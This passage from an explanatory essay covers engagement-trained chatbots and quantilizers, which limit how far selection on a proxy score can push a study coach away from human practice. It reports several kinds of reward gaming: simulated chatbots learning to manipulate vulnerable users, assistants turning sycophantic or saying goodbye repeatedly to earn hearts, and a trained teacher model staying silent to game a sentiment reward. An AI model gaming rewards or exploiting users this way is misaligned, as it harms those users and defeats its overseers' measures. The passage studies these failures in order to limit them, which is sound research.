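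Irvine and colleagues report no measure of users' wellbeing, and their preprint still has placeholders in place of some results. Williams and colleagues point to a 2023 news report about a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot from the same company. They think the published messages resemble what their own models learned and could have resulted from training for engagement, but this is a conjecture based on screenshots.

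Meta tested a more direct form of feedback training on its Meta AI assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user would react to a reply with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand replies. They trained the assistant to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe. In a live test, a version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. The 9.7% increase is only just statistically significant, and the significance calculation treats every message as independent even though one person can send many.

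The assistant became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. It also learned to say goodbye more, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The share of these replies rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still continuing the conversation. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version and consider it a healthy balance.

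This is much milder than what happened in the simulations and closer to the flattery of the GPT-4o update. But neither Chai nor Meta reported whether vulnerable people got different replies from everyone else. The closest evidence is Meta's breakdown by type of conversation, in which hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People may just like warmth more in those conversations, but lonely or dependent users are also most likely to be found there.

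### What memory adds

Giving a model a user's profile supplies the cues required to target that user, though it does not itself select the model's behavior by its results. Carroll argues that any information about a user lets a model exploit that person's particular weaknesses.

Recent studies have found that memory can make models more agreeable even without training on the individual user's ratings. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more sycophantic agreement and finds that models mirror people's views more when the context reveals more about them. However, memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building them, and context from users did not increase it in OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

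The way a system stores memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found that the memory systems made answers more sycophantic than when the models simply read the earlier conversations. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember. The paper proposes including the assistant's side of past conversations and summarizing the history. If a system keeps the nurse's belief that she is hopeless at algebra but not the coach's evidence to the contrary, a later session may start by agreeing with her. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a failure that only a system with memory can have, which is confirming "memories" of the user that it never stored.

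These studies measure agreement, not whether a model has learned what makes a particular person return. They also don't rule out harmless personalization. If the study coach remembers that the nurse dislikes formulas, it can explain probability with examples from a hospital ward and still tell her when her answer is wrong.

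## What a limit on selection guarantees: the quantilizer

A limit on selection that averages over users could fail to protect the 2% whom the model learned to exploit in Williams and colleagues' simulations. A limit on the probability ratio can avoid this because it can apply separately to each behavior in each situation. If human coaches send guilt-inducing messages to anxious learners in 1% of sessions and the company caps the ratio at 3, the model sends them to an anxious learner in at most 3% of sessions, no matter how well they work on her or how few learners are like her.

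The *quantilizer* is a method of choosing with such a cap built in. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI whose only task is to win money on the stock market. That goal includes no penalty for causing a crash along the way. Taylor wanted a system to pursue such a goal without going to extremes that its designers had forgotten to rule out.

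### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer ranks behaviors by a score, such as the predicted chance that the learner returns, then draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Each behavior above the cutoff gets probability p(a)/q, where p(a) is how often practitioners would produce it, and each behavior below gets zero. A behavior that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability.

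With eight equally common coaching styles and q = 1/4, the study coach uses each of the two best-scoring styles half the time. With q = 0.3, it uses each of those two in 41.7% of sessions and the third-best in 16.7%. At q = 1, the quantilizer simply imitates practitioners. As q shrinks toward zero, it comes to pick only the highest-scoring behavior that practitioners ever produce.

Taylor's proposal refines an older idea called satisficing, which means accepting any option that scores above some threshold. A satisficing coach that needs an 80% chance of a return visit might threaten the learner every day, since threats could meet that threshold. A quantilizer can use threats at most 1/q times as often as human coaches do.

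### The guarantee

The proof takes three lines:

1. No behavior becomes more than 1/q times likelier, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q, where Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer.
2. Multiplying both sides by any cost c(a) that is never negative gives Q(a) × c(a) ≤ p(a) × c(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all behaviors shows that the quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/q times the average cost under the base distribution.

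Suppose human coaches give harmful advice once in 1,000 sessions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives it at most ten times as often, or once in 100 sessions. It reaches that rate only if all the harmful sessions score in the top tenth. If the score is unrelated to harm, the rate stays at one in 1,000, and if harmful advice always scores below the top tenth, the rate falls to zero. To set this limit, the company needs to know only how often human coaches give harmful advice. It doesn't need to know how the score relates to harm, or be able to recognize harmful advice when the quantilizer gives it.

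The nurse's case, with her 80% chance of mastery under the right style and 40% under any other, shows what the company gets in return. If the score happens to rank the right style first, her chances improve as q falls:

| q | Her chance of mastery | Harmful advice, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 45% | 1 session in 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 1 in 250 |
| 1/8 | 80% | 1 in 125 |

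If the score ranks her best style last, every q below 1 leaves her worse off than imitation would, and her chance is only 40% when q is 7/8 or less. The theorem limits how much harm selection can add but doesn't guarantee that selection will help.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the highest average score of any rule that keeps average harm within 1/q times the human coaches' average, no matter which behaviors are harmful or how harmful they are. The company needs a guarantee this broad because it can't list all the harms in advance. If a rule made even one behavior more than 1/q times as likely as it is among the coaches, that behavior might be the only harmful one, and average harm would exceed the limit. So each behavior's share is at most p(a)/q. The best-scoring rule gives the top-scoring behavior its full share, then the next, and so on until the shares add up to 100%,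 as a quantilizer does.

Carey points out that some other ways of combining imitation with optimization lack this protection. For example, a program could rate each possible message by a weighted sum of its score and its likelihood under the human coaches, then send the message with the highest total. In any given situation, this program sends the same message every time. If human coaches would have written exactly that message once in a million sessions, its probability ratio is a million.

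### The same cap in ordinary methods

Several ways to personalize a study coach have a cap of this kind, although nobody designed them as quantilizers. Each cap below applies to a single choice or a single round of filtering.

| Method | Largest probability ratio | Example | Harm that coaches do once in 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q | q = 0.1 gives 10 | At most 1 in 100 |
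| Best of n drafts | n | 4 drafts give 4 | At most 1 in 250 |
| Imitating only successes | 1 / success rate | A 33% success rate gives 3.03 | At most 1 in 330 |
| Picking one of eight equally common styles | 8 | 8 | At most 1 in 125 |
| Releasing the winner of an A/B test | None | None | No limit |

The success rate of 33% comes from the earlier example of styles A and B. Filtering made style B 1.82 times as common, well below the cap of 3.03, because a behavior reaches the cap only if it succeeds every time. If each behavior either always succeeded or always failed, filtering would be a quantilizer, with q equal to the success rate.

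An A/B test has no cap because version B can include behavior that human coaches never show, and no multiple of the harm in their record bounds the harm this behavior might do. Carey proves that a rule can turn out arbitrarily badly if it gives such behavior any probability above zero.

Best-of-n uses the same cap less efficiently than a quantilizer does. With ten drafts, the ratio reaches 10 only at the very top of the ranking, and is about 6.3 at the 95th percentile and 3.9 at the 90th. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives the whole top tenth a ratio of 10, so its choice beats a fresh draft 95% of the time, compared with 91% for the best of ten. A quantilizer can match that 91% with q = 2/11, which caps the ratio at 5.5. In general, it can match best-of-n's win rate with a cap of (n + 1)/2, which carries a little over half the worst-case risk.

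A company with a language model that imitates coaches can come very close to a quantilizer by having the model write 100 drafts, scoring them, and sending one of the ten best at random, although *Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. On average, a given reply appears 100 × p(a) times among the drafts, and each copy has at most a one in ten chance of being sent, so the ratio of the reply's probability of being sent to p(a) can't exceed 10. Sending the single best of the 100 drafts would allow a ratio of up to 100.

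The company has to apply the cap at the level where its software chooses. A cap on individual messages also covers any group of them, so a thousand slightly different wordings of one threat are together still at most 1/q times as common as before. But, as with counting bits, a cap on the eight styles doesn't limit a search among the messages within each style.

### What the unmeasured effects have to be like

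Effects missing from the score can do good as well as harm. A session that scores badly on next-day returns may have taught the learner a great deal. The theorem about costs assumes that these effects can only do harm, but Carey worked out what a quantilizer guarantees in several cases where they can also do good. In the earlier notation, a behavior's true value is its measured reward U plus an unmeasured part I, and I averages at least −k over the demonstrations.

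In the case most favorable to quantilizers, the unmeasured part never exceeds some limit c. The average true value is then at least

average U − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

Take c = 0 first, so that unmeasured effects only subtract. Suppose the coaches' sessions have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and unmeasured effects cost an average of 2 points. Lowering q raises the average score but also the hidden loss that the company has to allow for:

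| q | Average score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

The guarantee is highest at q = 0.2. With a smaller q, the possible harm grows by more than the score does. If the hidden loss averaged 50 points instead of 2, no amount of selection would improve on the guarantee for imitation.

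Now suppose unmeasured effects can add as much as 10 points to a session. The guarantee at q = 0.2 drops from 80 to 40, which is below the 48 for imitation, and the best choice of q is about a half, with a guarantee of 61. The guarantee drops because the coaches' average hidden loss of 2 points could now come from many sessions that did some unseen good and a few that did a lot of harm, and a quantilizer might discard the good ones and keep the harmful ones. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value, a related weakness that Taylor herself identified.

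If the unmeasured part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. Any other rule makes some behavior more common and another less common. The behavior it makes more common might do enormous hidden harm, and the demonstrations would still look fine if equally large hidden good from the other behavior canceled it out.

A third possibility is that a session can lose at most c points to unmeasured effects but can gain any amount. Full optimization, which always picks the top-scoring behavior, then guarantees the top score minus c, and imitation guarantees the coaches' average minus k. Anything in between guarantees at most a weighted average of the two, so the company should choose whichever guarantees more. With the scores above, imitation guarantees 48, while full optimization guarantees 90 if c is 10 but only 20 if c is 80.

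Coaching seems closest to the first case. One session can do only a limited amount of unmeasured good, but it could do terrible harm, for instance by encouraging a learner's suicidal thoughts. But if the company scores sessions only by whether the learner returns, most of what she learns is unmeasured, so c is large and the guarantee is weak. Adding even a short quiz to the score would measure some of that learning and allow a smaller q.

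### Three small experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on the three simulated tasks in which optimizers had gamed the measured reward: the car on the hill, the hopping figure and the pinball table. The demonstrations were recordings of people playing each game, with 901 of the car, 3,835 of the hopping figure and 380 of pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by the measured reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained neural networks to imitate those. This is the same procedure as retraining a study coach on its most successful sessions.

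The quantilizers did better than the optimizers at all three intended tasks, but only the hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat pure imitation. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement over imitation in hopping, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the optimizers but not of imitation. The paper's description of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but Carey reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the only value that clearly beat imitation is outside the stated range.

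That success shows how a quantilizer can work when the proxy is poor. The measured reward was how far the figure leaned forward. In the human players' recordings, leaning further was correlated with hopping better, so the top 1% of recordings were also better than average at the real task. An optimizer, which was not limited to what the players had done, leaned until it fell over.

The theory didn't predict where quantilizers would do well. They had a guarantee only in pinball, the one task in which the unmeasured part had an upper limit, but they did poorly there. Too little data may be the reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four. The experiments were also small, and the imitating networks for the car and the hopping figure had only two layers of 20 units each.

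Carey also notes that the theorems apply to an exact quantilizer, while a network trained on a sample of recordings only approximates one. The same is true of a study coach retrained on its best sessions, which may generalize from a tendency that is only slight in those sessions. Williams and colleagues may have seen this kind of generalization when their models still produced clearly harmful replies after screening removed most examples of them. Choosing among drafts from an unchanged model avoids the problem because every draft comes from the base distribution.

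### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits of output?

Some critics argue that the quantilizer is a failure because it is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. Researchers had already considered making a powerful AI safe by restricting its output, and those at MIRI were generally not satisfied with the idea.

Suppose an optimizer may choose any plan that can be written in n bits. If random plans come from a rich enough source, such as random computer programs, about one in 2ⁿ of them will do the same thing as the optimizer's choice, so a quantilizer with q near 1/2ⁿ will do about as well. Now suppose a quantilizer draws from the top 1/2ⁿ of plans. An optimizer could search a fixed list of random plans and would probably find one that good among the first 2ⁿ or so. It would then need only about n bits to give that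 plan's position in the list. Each can therefore match the other, give or take a constant number of bits.

The first half fails for a study coach, because human coaching is not a rich source of plans in this sense. A dangerous computer program may be short, in which case choosing programs at random will produce it fairly often. Human coaches don't produce it at all, however short it is, so a quantilizer based on them won't either.

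The second half still holds. Suppose a very capable optimizer reads eight drafts from the imitator and can say only which one to send, so that it outputs 3 bits and the result is best-of-eight. The critics are right that this is an optimizer with a narrow output, but it can only choose among eight drafts that an experienced coach might have written. How safe a given number of bits is depends on the base distribution. If the base distribution were random strings of letters, q would have to be astronomically small to produce even one sensible sentence, and a cap of 1/q would protect nobody.

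The objection is stronger when q is very small. If q is one in a million, the optimizer has about 20 bits of selection, enough to pick replies so unusual that the coaches' ordinary record provides little information about them.

### Doubts about language models as the base

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar worry about quantilizers built from language models. The base distribution is what a model trained on human text writes when prompted with a description of a good, capable person doing a task. A single draw should be about as useful and safe as such a person. The best of very many draws could be the work of a biologist more capable than any now alive, but it could also be the output of a simulated AI that is only pretending to be a good biologist. Because the extra ability comes from favoring unlikely outputs, the post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous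 than the underlying model to about the same extent that it is more powerful.

It is also expensive, because getting log₂(1/q) bits of selection takes about 1/q drafts, so ten bits takes about a thousand. A developer might do better to spend the money on a larger model.

One commenter on the post replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems trained directly for results, not safer than the model they draw from. The commenter thought training a second model on the selected outputs might avoid the drawback, but was more worried that the base distribution might itself be unsafe.

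For the study coach, the worry about extreme ability matters little, because the company is only trying to find which of several ordinary styles suits the nurse, and a q of 1/4 is already useful for that. The safety of the base distribution matters much more. The guarantee caps harm at a multiple of the imitator's rate, not the human coaches' rate, and an imitator built on a general-purpose language model was trained on much besides coaching. If the imitator gives harmful advice in one session in 100, compared with one in 1,000 for the coaches, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could give harmful advice in one session in ten.

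By Carey's theorem, the guarantee holds as long as the average harm over the base distribution is limited, even if a single action can be arbitrarily harmful. So another commenter wasn't quite right that the guarantee disappears if there is no upper limit on an action's hidden harm. The comment does point to a practical difficulty, though, because the company has to estimate that average. If reviewers check 3,000 of the imitator's sessions and find no harmful advice, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. For a harm that occurs once in a million sessions, they would need to check about three million, and a harm that rare could still account for most of the average if it is severe enough.

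### When the score itself is wrong

A company can measure how often or how badly its score is mistaken, instead of measuring the harm in the base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees false rewards in some states. The paper's quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If 20 states are above the threshold and one of them has a false reward, an agent that maximizes observed reward may settle in that state every time, while the quantilizing agent does so 5% of the time. The protection weakens as the share of false states above the threshold grows, and it disappears if all of them could be false. It would do little good for a study coach scored on return visits if most of the highest-scoring messages worked by making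 learners feel guilty.

Most real scores are a little off for every reply. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study best-of-n sampling with such a score. They prove that with an ideal number of drafts, it can be as good as any method if the base model gives enough probability to good replies. They also prove that with too many drafts, it ends up picking replies that the score overrates.

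The cap on the probability ratio limits how fast this can happen. Let ε be the root mean square of the score's error on ordinary drafts. The average error among the selected replies equals the average, over ordinary drafts, of the probability ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the root mean square of the ratio. The ratio averages 1 and never exceeds n, so its mean square is at most n. The average error among the selected replies is therefore at most √n × ε.

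If the score runs from 0 to 1 and is typically off by 0.05, the average error is at most 0.1 for the best of four drafts, but the limit rises to 0.5, half the scale, for the best of a hundred. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that this growth with √n does occur in the worst case, by constructing an example in which best-of-n falls short of the best achievable result by at least about 0.17 × √n × ε.

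This grows more slowly than the harm in Taylor's theorem, which can rise in proportion to the cap, because limiting the mean square error restricts rare but enormous mistakes more tightly than limiting the average does. A company that has tested its score against three-month mastery could therefore allow more selection than one that knows only how often its coaches do harm.

Huang and colleagues also propose an alternative to best-of-n that discounts uncertain scores, and they prove that its results don't get worse as the number of drafts grows. With ordinary best-of-n, the company has to choose the number of drafts itself, and the more accurate its scoring, the more drafts it can safely use.

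## Whether the limit holds over many users, many turns and repeated retraining

A quantilizer guarantees that, in a single choice, no behavior becomes more than 1/q times as common as it is among practitioners. But the study coach replies many times to each learner, the company may retrain the coach on its own sessions, and thousands of learners may get the same version. The limit can fail in each of these cases even if the company applies it correctly every time. Figures below without a named source are calculated from the definition of the limit, not measured.

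### Many turns with one learner

Suppose the study coach uses q = 1/2 for every reply, so it always draws from the better-scoring half of what human coaches might say next. Each reply becomes at most twice as likely as it would be from a human coach. These ratios multiply, so a session of 20 replies can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

*InterQ-RL* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, gives the identity behind this. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of everything both sides say. A learner responds with the same probabilities to two coaches who have said the same things to her, so her probabilities cancel in the ratio between the coaches. The ratio for the conversation is then the product of the ratios for the coach's replies.

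Suppose a human coach is equally likely at each turn to give the learner the next step or to let her look for it. By chance, the coach would give her every step in about one 20-step session in a million. If learners are more likely to come back when they are given the step, the quantilizing coach gives it at every turn of every session. No single reply looks unusual, but the learner never solves anything herself.

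The risk of some harms doesn't multiply with each reply. If coaches say something cruel in one reply in 20,000, regardless of the earlier conversation, they do so in about one 20-reply session in 1,000, and setting q = 1/2 at most doubles that rate. The million-fold ratio matters for harms that build up over many ordinary replies, such as dependence. The Chai chatbot sent the best of four drafts for every message, which could make a given message at most 4 times as likely and a given series of 20 messages at most about a trillion times as likely.

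The simplest repair is to apply q = 1/2 once to a whole session or course. The cap for the session is then 2, and a learner gets all 20 steps in at most two sessions in a million. The company could choose a style at the start of the course and have the coach purely imitate human coaches in every later reply. It could also spread the same allowance over the session, but each reply would then have a cap of only 2^(1/20), or 1.035, which lets the coach discard just the worst-scoring 3.4% of what human coaches would say. Either way, the company gets 1 bit of selection per session instead of 20.

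In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose limiting where a system's actions lead. In one of their simulations, a program gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes and is scored partly on saving money. It can give slightly less insulin than the standard policy at each step, so every dose looks nearly normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore limit how much the program's *occupancy measure*, which is how often each combination of state and action occurs, can differ from the standard policy's. A neural network estimates this difference by learning to tell records of the two policies apart.

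On the measure of patients' health, in thousands, the standard policy scored −72.6 and a program trained on health scored −43.4. Training on the cheap-insulin score with no limit gave −599. Limiting the doses raised this only to between −73 and −75, no better than the standard policy, while limiting states and doses together raised it to −47.6. The results with limits are for the best of several penalty strengths, which a company can't identify without measuring health. For the study coach, the states might include how often a learner attempts a problem before asking for help. The company would keep this rate close to that of learners with human coaches, but this wouldn't protect against changes the company doesn't record.

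Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that shows what repeated selection costs. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true outcome under human coaches, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is the average probability ratio under the selecting system, minus 1. Treat a whole course as one choice and draw from the better half. The ratio is 2, so χ² is 1, and if the scores follow a bell curve the proxy gain is about 0.8. Mastery then can't fall as long as r is at least about 0.6. With 20 separate halvings, χ² can reach a million, and at the same correlation the subtracted term can reach about 800 standard deviations. The guarantee is then empty.

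They expect this to matter soon for chatbots. Much current training rewards a single reply, and for one reply the limit on actions and the limit on states are the same. The two limits differ once developers train on conversations of many turns.

### Repeated retraining

Suppose the company keeps the better half of its coach's sessions, trains a new coach to imitate them, and then does the same with the new coach's sessions. Each round can at most double how common a behavior is, but after ten rounds the behavior can be up to 1,024 times as common as in the original demonstrations.

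Retraining only on successful sessions has a similar effect. In the earlier example of styles A and B, B starts with 10% of sessions and succeeds twice as often as A, so each round doubles its odds. After ten rounds, the odds have gone from 1:9 to 1,024:9, which puts B in 99% of sessions. This is good if success means mastery, but if success means that the user came back the next day, guilt-inducing messages spread in the same way.

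Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied image generators that are repeatedly retrained on users' choices. In each round, users pick one of K images, and the next model trains on the picks. One round can multiply an image's probability by at most K. They prove that when K is very large, t rounds are equivalent to training the original model for reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Ten rounds of imitating users' picks therefore amount to optimizing reward with a tenth of the penalty for one round. Without fresh original data, the average reward rises toward the highest level the first model could reach, and the variation in reward disappears.

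They also ran the loop on a model that generates small photographs in ten classes, keeping 2,500 of the 50,000 images it produced each round. When the filter favored images that a classifier rated likely to be airplanes, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds, as expected. In a second run, the filter favored images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than others. A company that kept the sessions its quality rater scored with the most confidence could lose whole coaching styles without anyone deciding to drop them.

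Differences among users don't prevent the collapse. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows for people with different tastes who choose inconsistently, and the loop still ends up with whatever has the highest average appeal. A small change in what people reward can also change the final result entirely. If one style succeeds 51% of the time and another 50%, only the first remains after enough rounds, and swapping the two figures reverses the result.

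Mixing enough of the original data into every round fixes both problems. Both papers give the same threshold, a share above 1 − 1/K, which is half for K = 2 and three-quarters for K = 4. Above that threshold, Ferbach and colleagues show that divergence from the original stays bounded, and Zhao and colleagues show that the loop settles on one stable result.

If a share s of the training data comes from the original transcripts and the rest from the better half of the latest sessions, a cap of c on the probability ratio becomes s + 2(1 − s)c after the next round.

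| Original transcripts in each round | Cap after 1 round | Cap after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1,024 | No limit |
| Half | 1.5 | 6 | No limit |
| Two-thirds | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |

Keeping the original transcripts at two-thirds of the data in every round loses most of the improvement. Style B settles at about 16% of sessions, slightly less than when the company filters the original transcripts once and stops. A company that wants to keep the original limit may as well filter once. If it retrains repeatedly, it has to compare each new coach with a frozen copy of the first imitator, because a comparison with the previous version misses the change that accumulates over rounds. Meta's ceiling on the win rate of each new chat model relied on a comparison with the previous version.

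Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object that staying close to a trusted reference also blocks legitimate improvement. Their method needs no such reference. When a reward is surprising, the system forecasts what would happen if it learned from the experience and if it didn't, then scores both outcomes by its current estimate of what is valuable. It discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a worse score. In four grid puzzles and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. In the robot tasks, a version that stopped learning early did much worse.

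The method needs starting data free of cheating, which the human coaches' transcripts might supply. If the value estimate is off by at most ε, learning from one accepted experience lowers the true value by at most 2ε compared with ignoring it. But the estimate keeps changing as the system learns, and the theorem, like a per-round cap, doesn't prevent many small losses from adding up.

### Limits on the average and limits for each learner

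Suppose human coaches do serious harm in 0.1% of sessions, and the company sets q = 0.1 so that harm can't exceed 1%. If the company checks only the overall rate, the study coach could harm a vulnerable 2% of learners in half their sessions, harm nobody else, and still meet the limit, since half of 2% is 1%. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots learned roughly this pattern. A cap for each learner would keep every learner's risk from exceeding 1%, provided that human coaches harm vulnerable learners no more often than others.

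That proviso may well be false. Suppose all the harm that human coaches do already falls on the vulnerable 2% of learners. An overall rate of 0.1% then means harm in 5% of their sessions, and a tenfold cap for each learner allows 50%, the same rate that averaging over all learners allowed. The company therefore has to know how often human coaches harm this group. Where that rate is high, it should use a q close to 1 or simply imitate the coaches. If it can't tell who is vulnerable, it has to use the cautious q for everybody.

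A filter can also break the limit for one group without anyone noticing. By Bayes' rule, the cap on how many times as common a behavior can become with one type of learner is one over the share of their sessions that pass the filter. If the company retrains on the best tenth of all sessions, the cap appears to be 10, but if only 1% of anxious learners' sessions pass, a behavior can become 100 times as common with them. The company avoids this by ranking each session only against sessions with similar learners.

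Building the limit in takes less work than checking for it afterwards. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 among the vulnerable 2%, reviewers would need 3,000 harmless sessions from that group, which means checking about 150,000 sessions if they sample at random. If the system instead drafts several replies with the imitator for this particular learner and chooses among them, the cap applies to her automatically.

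### One mistake for everybody

Suppose 1,000 human coaches teach 100 learners each, and each coach independently has a one in 1,000 chance of adopting a bad method that sets back all their learners. On average, one coach adopts it and 100 learners are set back. Suppose instead that the company uses q = 0.1 to pick a single version of the study coach for all 100,000 learners. That version has at most a 1% chance of using the bad method, so the expected number of learners set back is at most 1,000, or ten times the human figure, matching the theorem's bound.

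But those 1,000 learners are an average over a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that all 100,000 are. With independent coaches, the chance that even eleven of them adopt the method at once is about one in a hundred million. The theorem limits the expected harm to each learner, but not how many learners are harmed together. To limit that number too, the company would have to treat the choice for all 100,000 as a single behavior, and human coaches would practically never all use the bad method.

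If every harmed learner counts equally, the difference is irrelevant because only the expected number of harmed learners matters. But there are two reasons to think the difference matters. Remedial teaching is scarce, so 100 learners who fell behind can get help more easily than 100,000. The harm is also harder to notice when all learners fall behind together, because no other coach's learners are doing better by comparison.

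Researchers have discussed a similar problem in hiring and lending as *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers use the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgments would, because its failures are correlated. However, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. Their doubt applies only partly to coaching. A rejected applicant cares whether every other employer will reject her too, but a learner usually has only one coach, so the concern is how many learners are harmed at the same time.

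Drawing separately for each learner partly fixes the problem. It turns a 1% chance of harming everyone into a near certainty of harming about 1,000 people. The expected number of people harmed is the same, but the company can compare them with the 99,000 others and stop once it sees the difference.

Separate draws don't correct mistakes in the imitator itself. One model has replaced 1,000 coaches, so its blind spots affect every learner even at q = 1. The company could train several imitators on different coaches, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* also cites support for the idea that systems sharing a foundation model or training data tend to fail the same people.

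### Learners unlike any in the recordings

All of these calculations assume that the imitator knows what human coaches would do. For the forty-year-old nurse, whom no learner in the recordings resembles, it has to guess. Suppose three accounts of how coaches treat someone like her fit the recordings equally well:

| The coach's next move | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
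| Explain | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Drill | 30% | 30% | 20% | 26.7% | 20% |
| Ask a question | 20% | 37% | 40% | 32.3% | 20% |
| Warn that she'll fail without daily sessions | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

A *Bayesian* imitator predicts the average of all the accounts, weighted by how probable each one is. If the first account is correct, coaches would never give the warning, but the imitator gives it 1% of the time. If the warning is also the best way to bring her back, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives it 10% of the time. That is ten times the imitator's rate, but no finite multiple of the coaches' rate of zero.

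Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this problem is general and that more data barely helps. They studied systems that maximize reward while keeping a small KL divergence from an imitator. Training an imitator ensures that it gives reasonable probability to whatever the trusted people do. Safety needs the converse, that it gives almost none to what they would never do, and a careful predictor can't promise that in a new situation. Their proof works as follows:

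1. Take any account of the trusted people that fits the data. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts whatever earns nearly the highest reward.
2. The data can't tell the two apart, because the event isn't in it.
3. The imitator considers shorter descriptions more probable. If describing the event and the reward takes Δ extra bits, the variant keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original account's weight.
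4. Once the event occurs, a system can switch to the high-reward behavior at a total KL cost of about Δ bits, however long it continues.

If Δ were 10 bits, the imitator would give the switch a weight of about one in 1,024, and a quantilizer with a q that small could choose it every time. More data rules out only the events that have now occurred, and a coaching company will always have new ones ahead, such as the first learner on a new syllabus. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

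The proof concerns an ideal predictor, impossible to build, that weighs every computable hypothesis. To see whether any of it applies in practice, the researchers trained Mixtral, a language model, to play a teacher. The teacher's reward was another program's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, measured from Mixtral before this training.

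The teacher learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher could enforce this almost from the start, and with 10 it was moderately successful. In both cases, it used most of the budget on the first few replies and almost none to continue the silence after that. An automated judge preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat version's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version's in 89%.

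A budget of 10 nats is enough for a trained model to always produce a pattern that the imitator produces in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's apologies with silence, as the trained model did, so the model had probably moved further from real teachers than its budget suggested. They also found that empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, and therefore less divergence per word. They advise developers to measure total divergence over the conversation rather than divergence per word.

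The evidence is limited to seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. The runs also don't test the theory's claim that the learned pattern is simple because it maximizes reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. For a study coach that chooses once with q = 1/4, the danger is small, since a guess of 1% can become at most 4%. But choosing with q = 1/2 at each of 20 replies can use up to 20 bits (13.9 nats), which is more than the silent teacher needed.

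### Imitators that hold back when unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps every account that is still reasonably probable and gives each behavior the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, as in the last column of the table. Those probabilities add up to 70%, and the other 30% of the time the system asks a human coach what to do. It never gives the warning, because under at least one of those accounts, coaches never would. The researchers call this replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

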